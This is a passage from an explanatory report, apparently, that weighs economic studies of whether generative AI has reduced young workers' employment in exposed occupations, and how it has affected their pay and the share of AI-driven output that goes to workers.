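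Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the education adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college, it will hurt occupations with many graduates, and adjusting for education would hide that harm. But graduates who studied during the pandemic may also have learned less, which would make employers less willing to hire them regardless of AI. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

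### Was the decline already under way?

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had begun to fall relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that if the fall were only a return to normal, it would have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back at its earlier level. Instead, it continued after interest rates had peaked.

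AI may still not account for all 17 points. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and causes other than AI probably explain the earlier losses. AI's effect could plausibly have taken until 2024 to appear, because few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release.

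Earlier recessions are another reason for caution. Meng and Chen applied the same exposure ratings to the periods after the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions and found that young workers in exposed industries lost about as much ground then, long before generative AI, as they have recently. Older workers in those industries also lost jobs after the earlier recessions, whereas recently their employment has held steady or grown. The recent decline among young workers is also unusually large for a period without a recession. Similar losses among young workers can therefore happen without generative AI, but an ordinary downturn does not explain the recent pattern well either.

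A more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with those that do not, and so far the results conflict. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger find that American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. Another study associates GitHub Copilot with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard find that young workers' employment has not fallen more in workplaces that encourage AI use than in other workplaces. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI tools, but if AI were the main cause of the decline everywhere, the Danish workplaces that encourage its use should have shown larger losses.

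Some evidence links the losses to AI use. In the American states where people use Claude most, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 19%, and the decline is smallest in the states where people use it least. However, some states may use Claude heavily because they have a large technology industry, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in the industry. Given this comparison and the results on automation, AI has probably contributed to the decline, but how much is uncertain.

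### Pay has not followed employment

The payroll study finds little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age, although lower demand for young workers in exposed occupations might be expected to reduce their pay. Hiring fewer beginners can raise average pay, so the study also examines workers who stayed with one employer and new hires separately. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, whatever the workers' age. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

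There are several possible reasons. Employers rarely cut salaries and may find it easier to leave a post empty. AI may also take over easy tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others, so gains and losses in pay cancel out. The data also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, so they would not show cuts to these forms of pay, which make up a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed occupations.

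Makridis and Johnston find small gains in pay. By 2023–2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI had raised hourly wages by 1.0% to 1.1%. The gain was 1.4% for college graduates and 0.46% for other workers. It was also 1.4% for workers aged 22 to 30, compared with 0.95% for older ones, so young people with jobs in exposed fields seem to have done well even as employers hired fewer of them. The estimated gains are much larger when they include workers who moved to better-paid occupations.

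By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo find wage losses in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while the highest earners had no significant loss.

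These figures probably describe the level of pay rather than its annual growth. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000. AI alone is unlikely to explain the estimate for service workers. Few service jobs involve heavy use of Claude, so a handful of occupations may account for the result. Low-paid workers also got large raises in 2021 and 2022, and slower pay growth after that could be mistaken for harm from AI.

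The two studies disagree about whether exposure raises or lowers average pay, but in both, better-educated or better-paid workers do better. This would widen the pay gap between high-preparation and low-preparation occupations. Beginners in high-preparation occupations have no such advantage in employment, and young workers there have struggled even in some less exposed jobs. Graduates already working in an exposed profession may therefore be earning slightly more than before while others with the same degree are unable to enter it.

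Workers' gains are also small compared with their employers'. In Makridis and Johnston's results, output rises by about 10% and total wages by 4.8%. Since wages make up about 60% of output, workers receive roughly 29 cents of each extra dollar. The rest goes to the owners of firms, so comparing pay between job zones leaves out most of the income that AI seems to have added.
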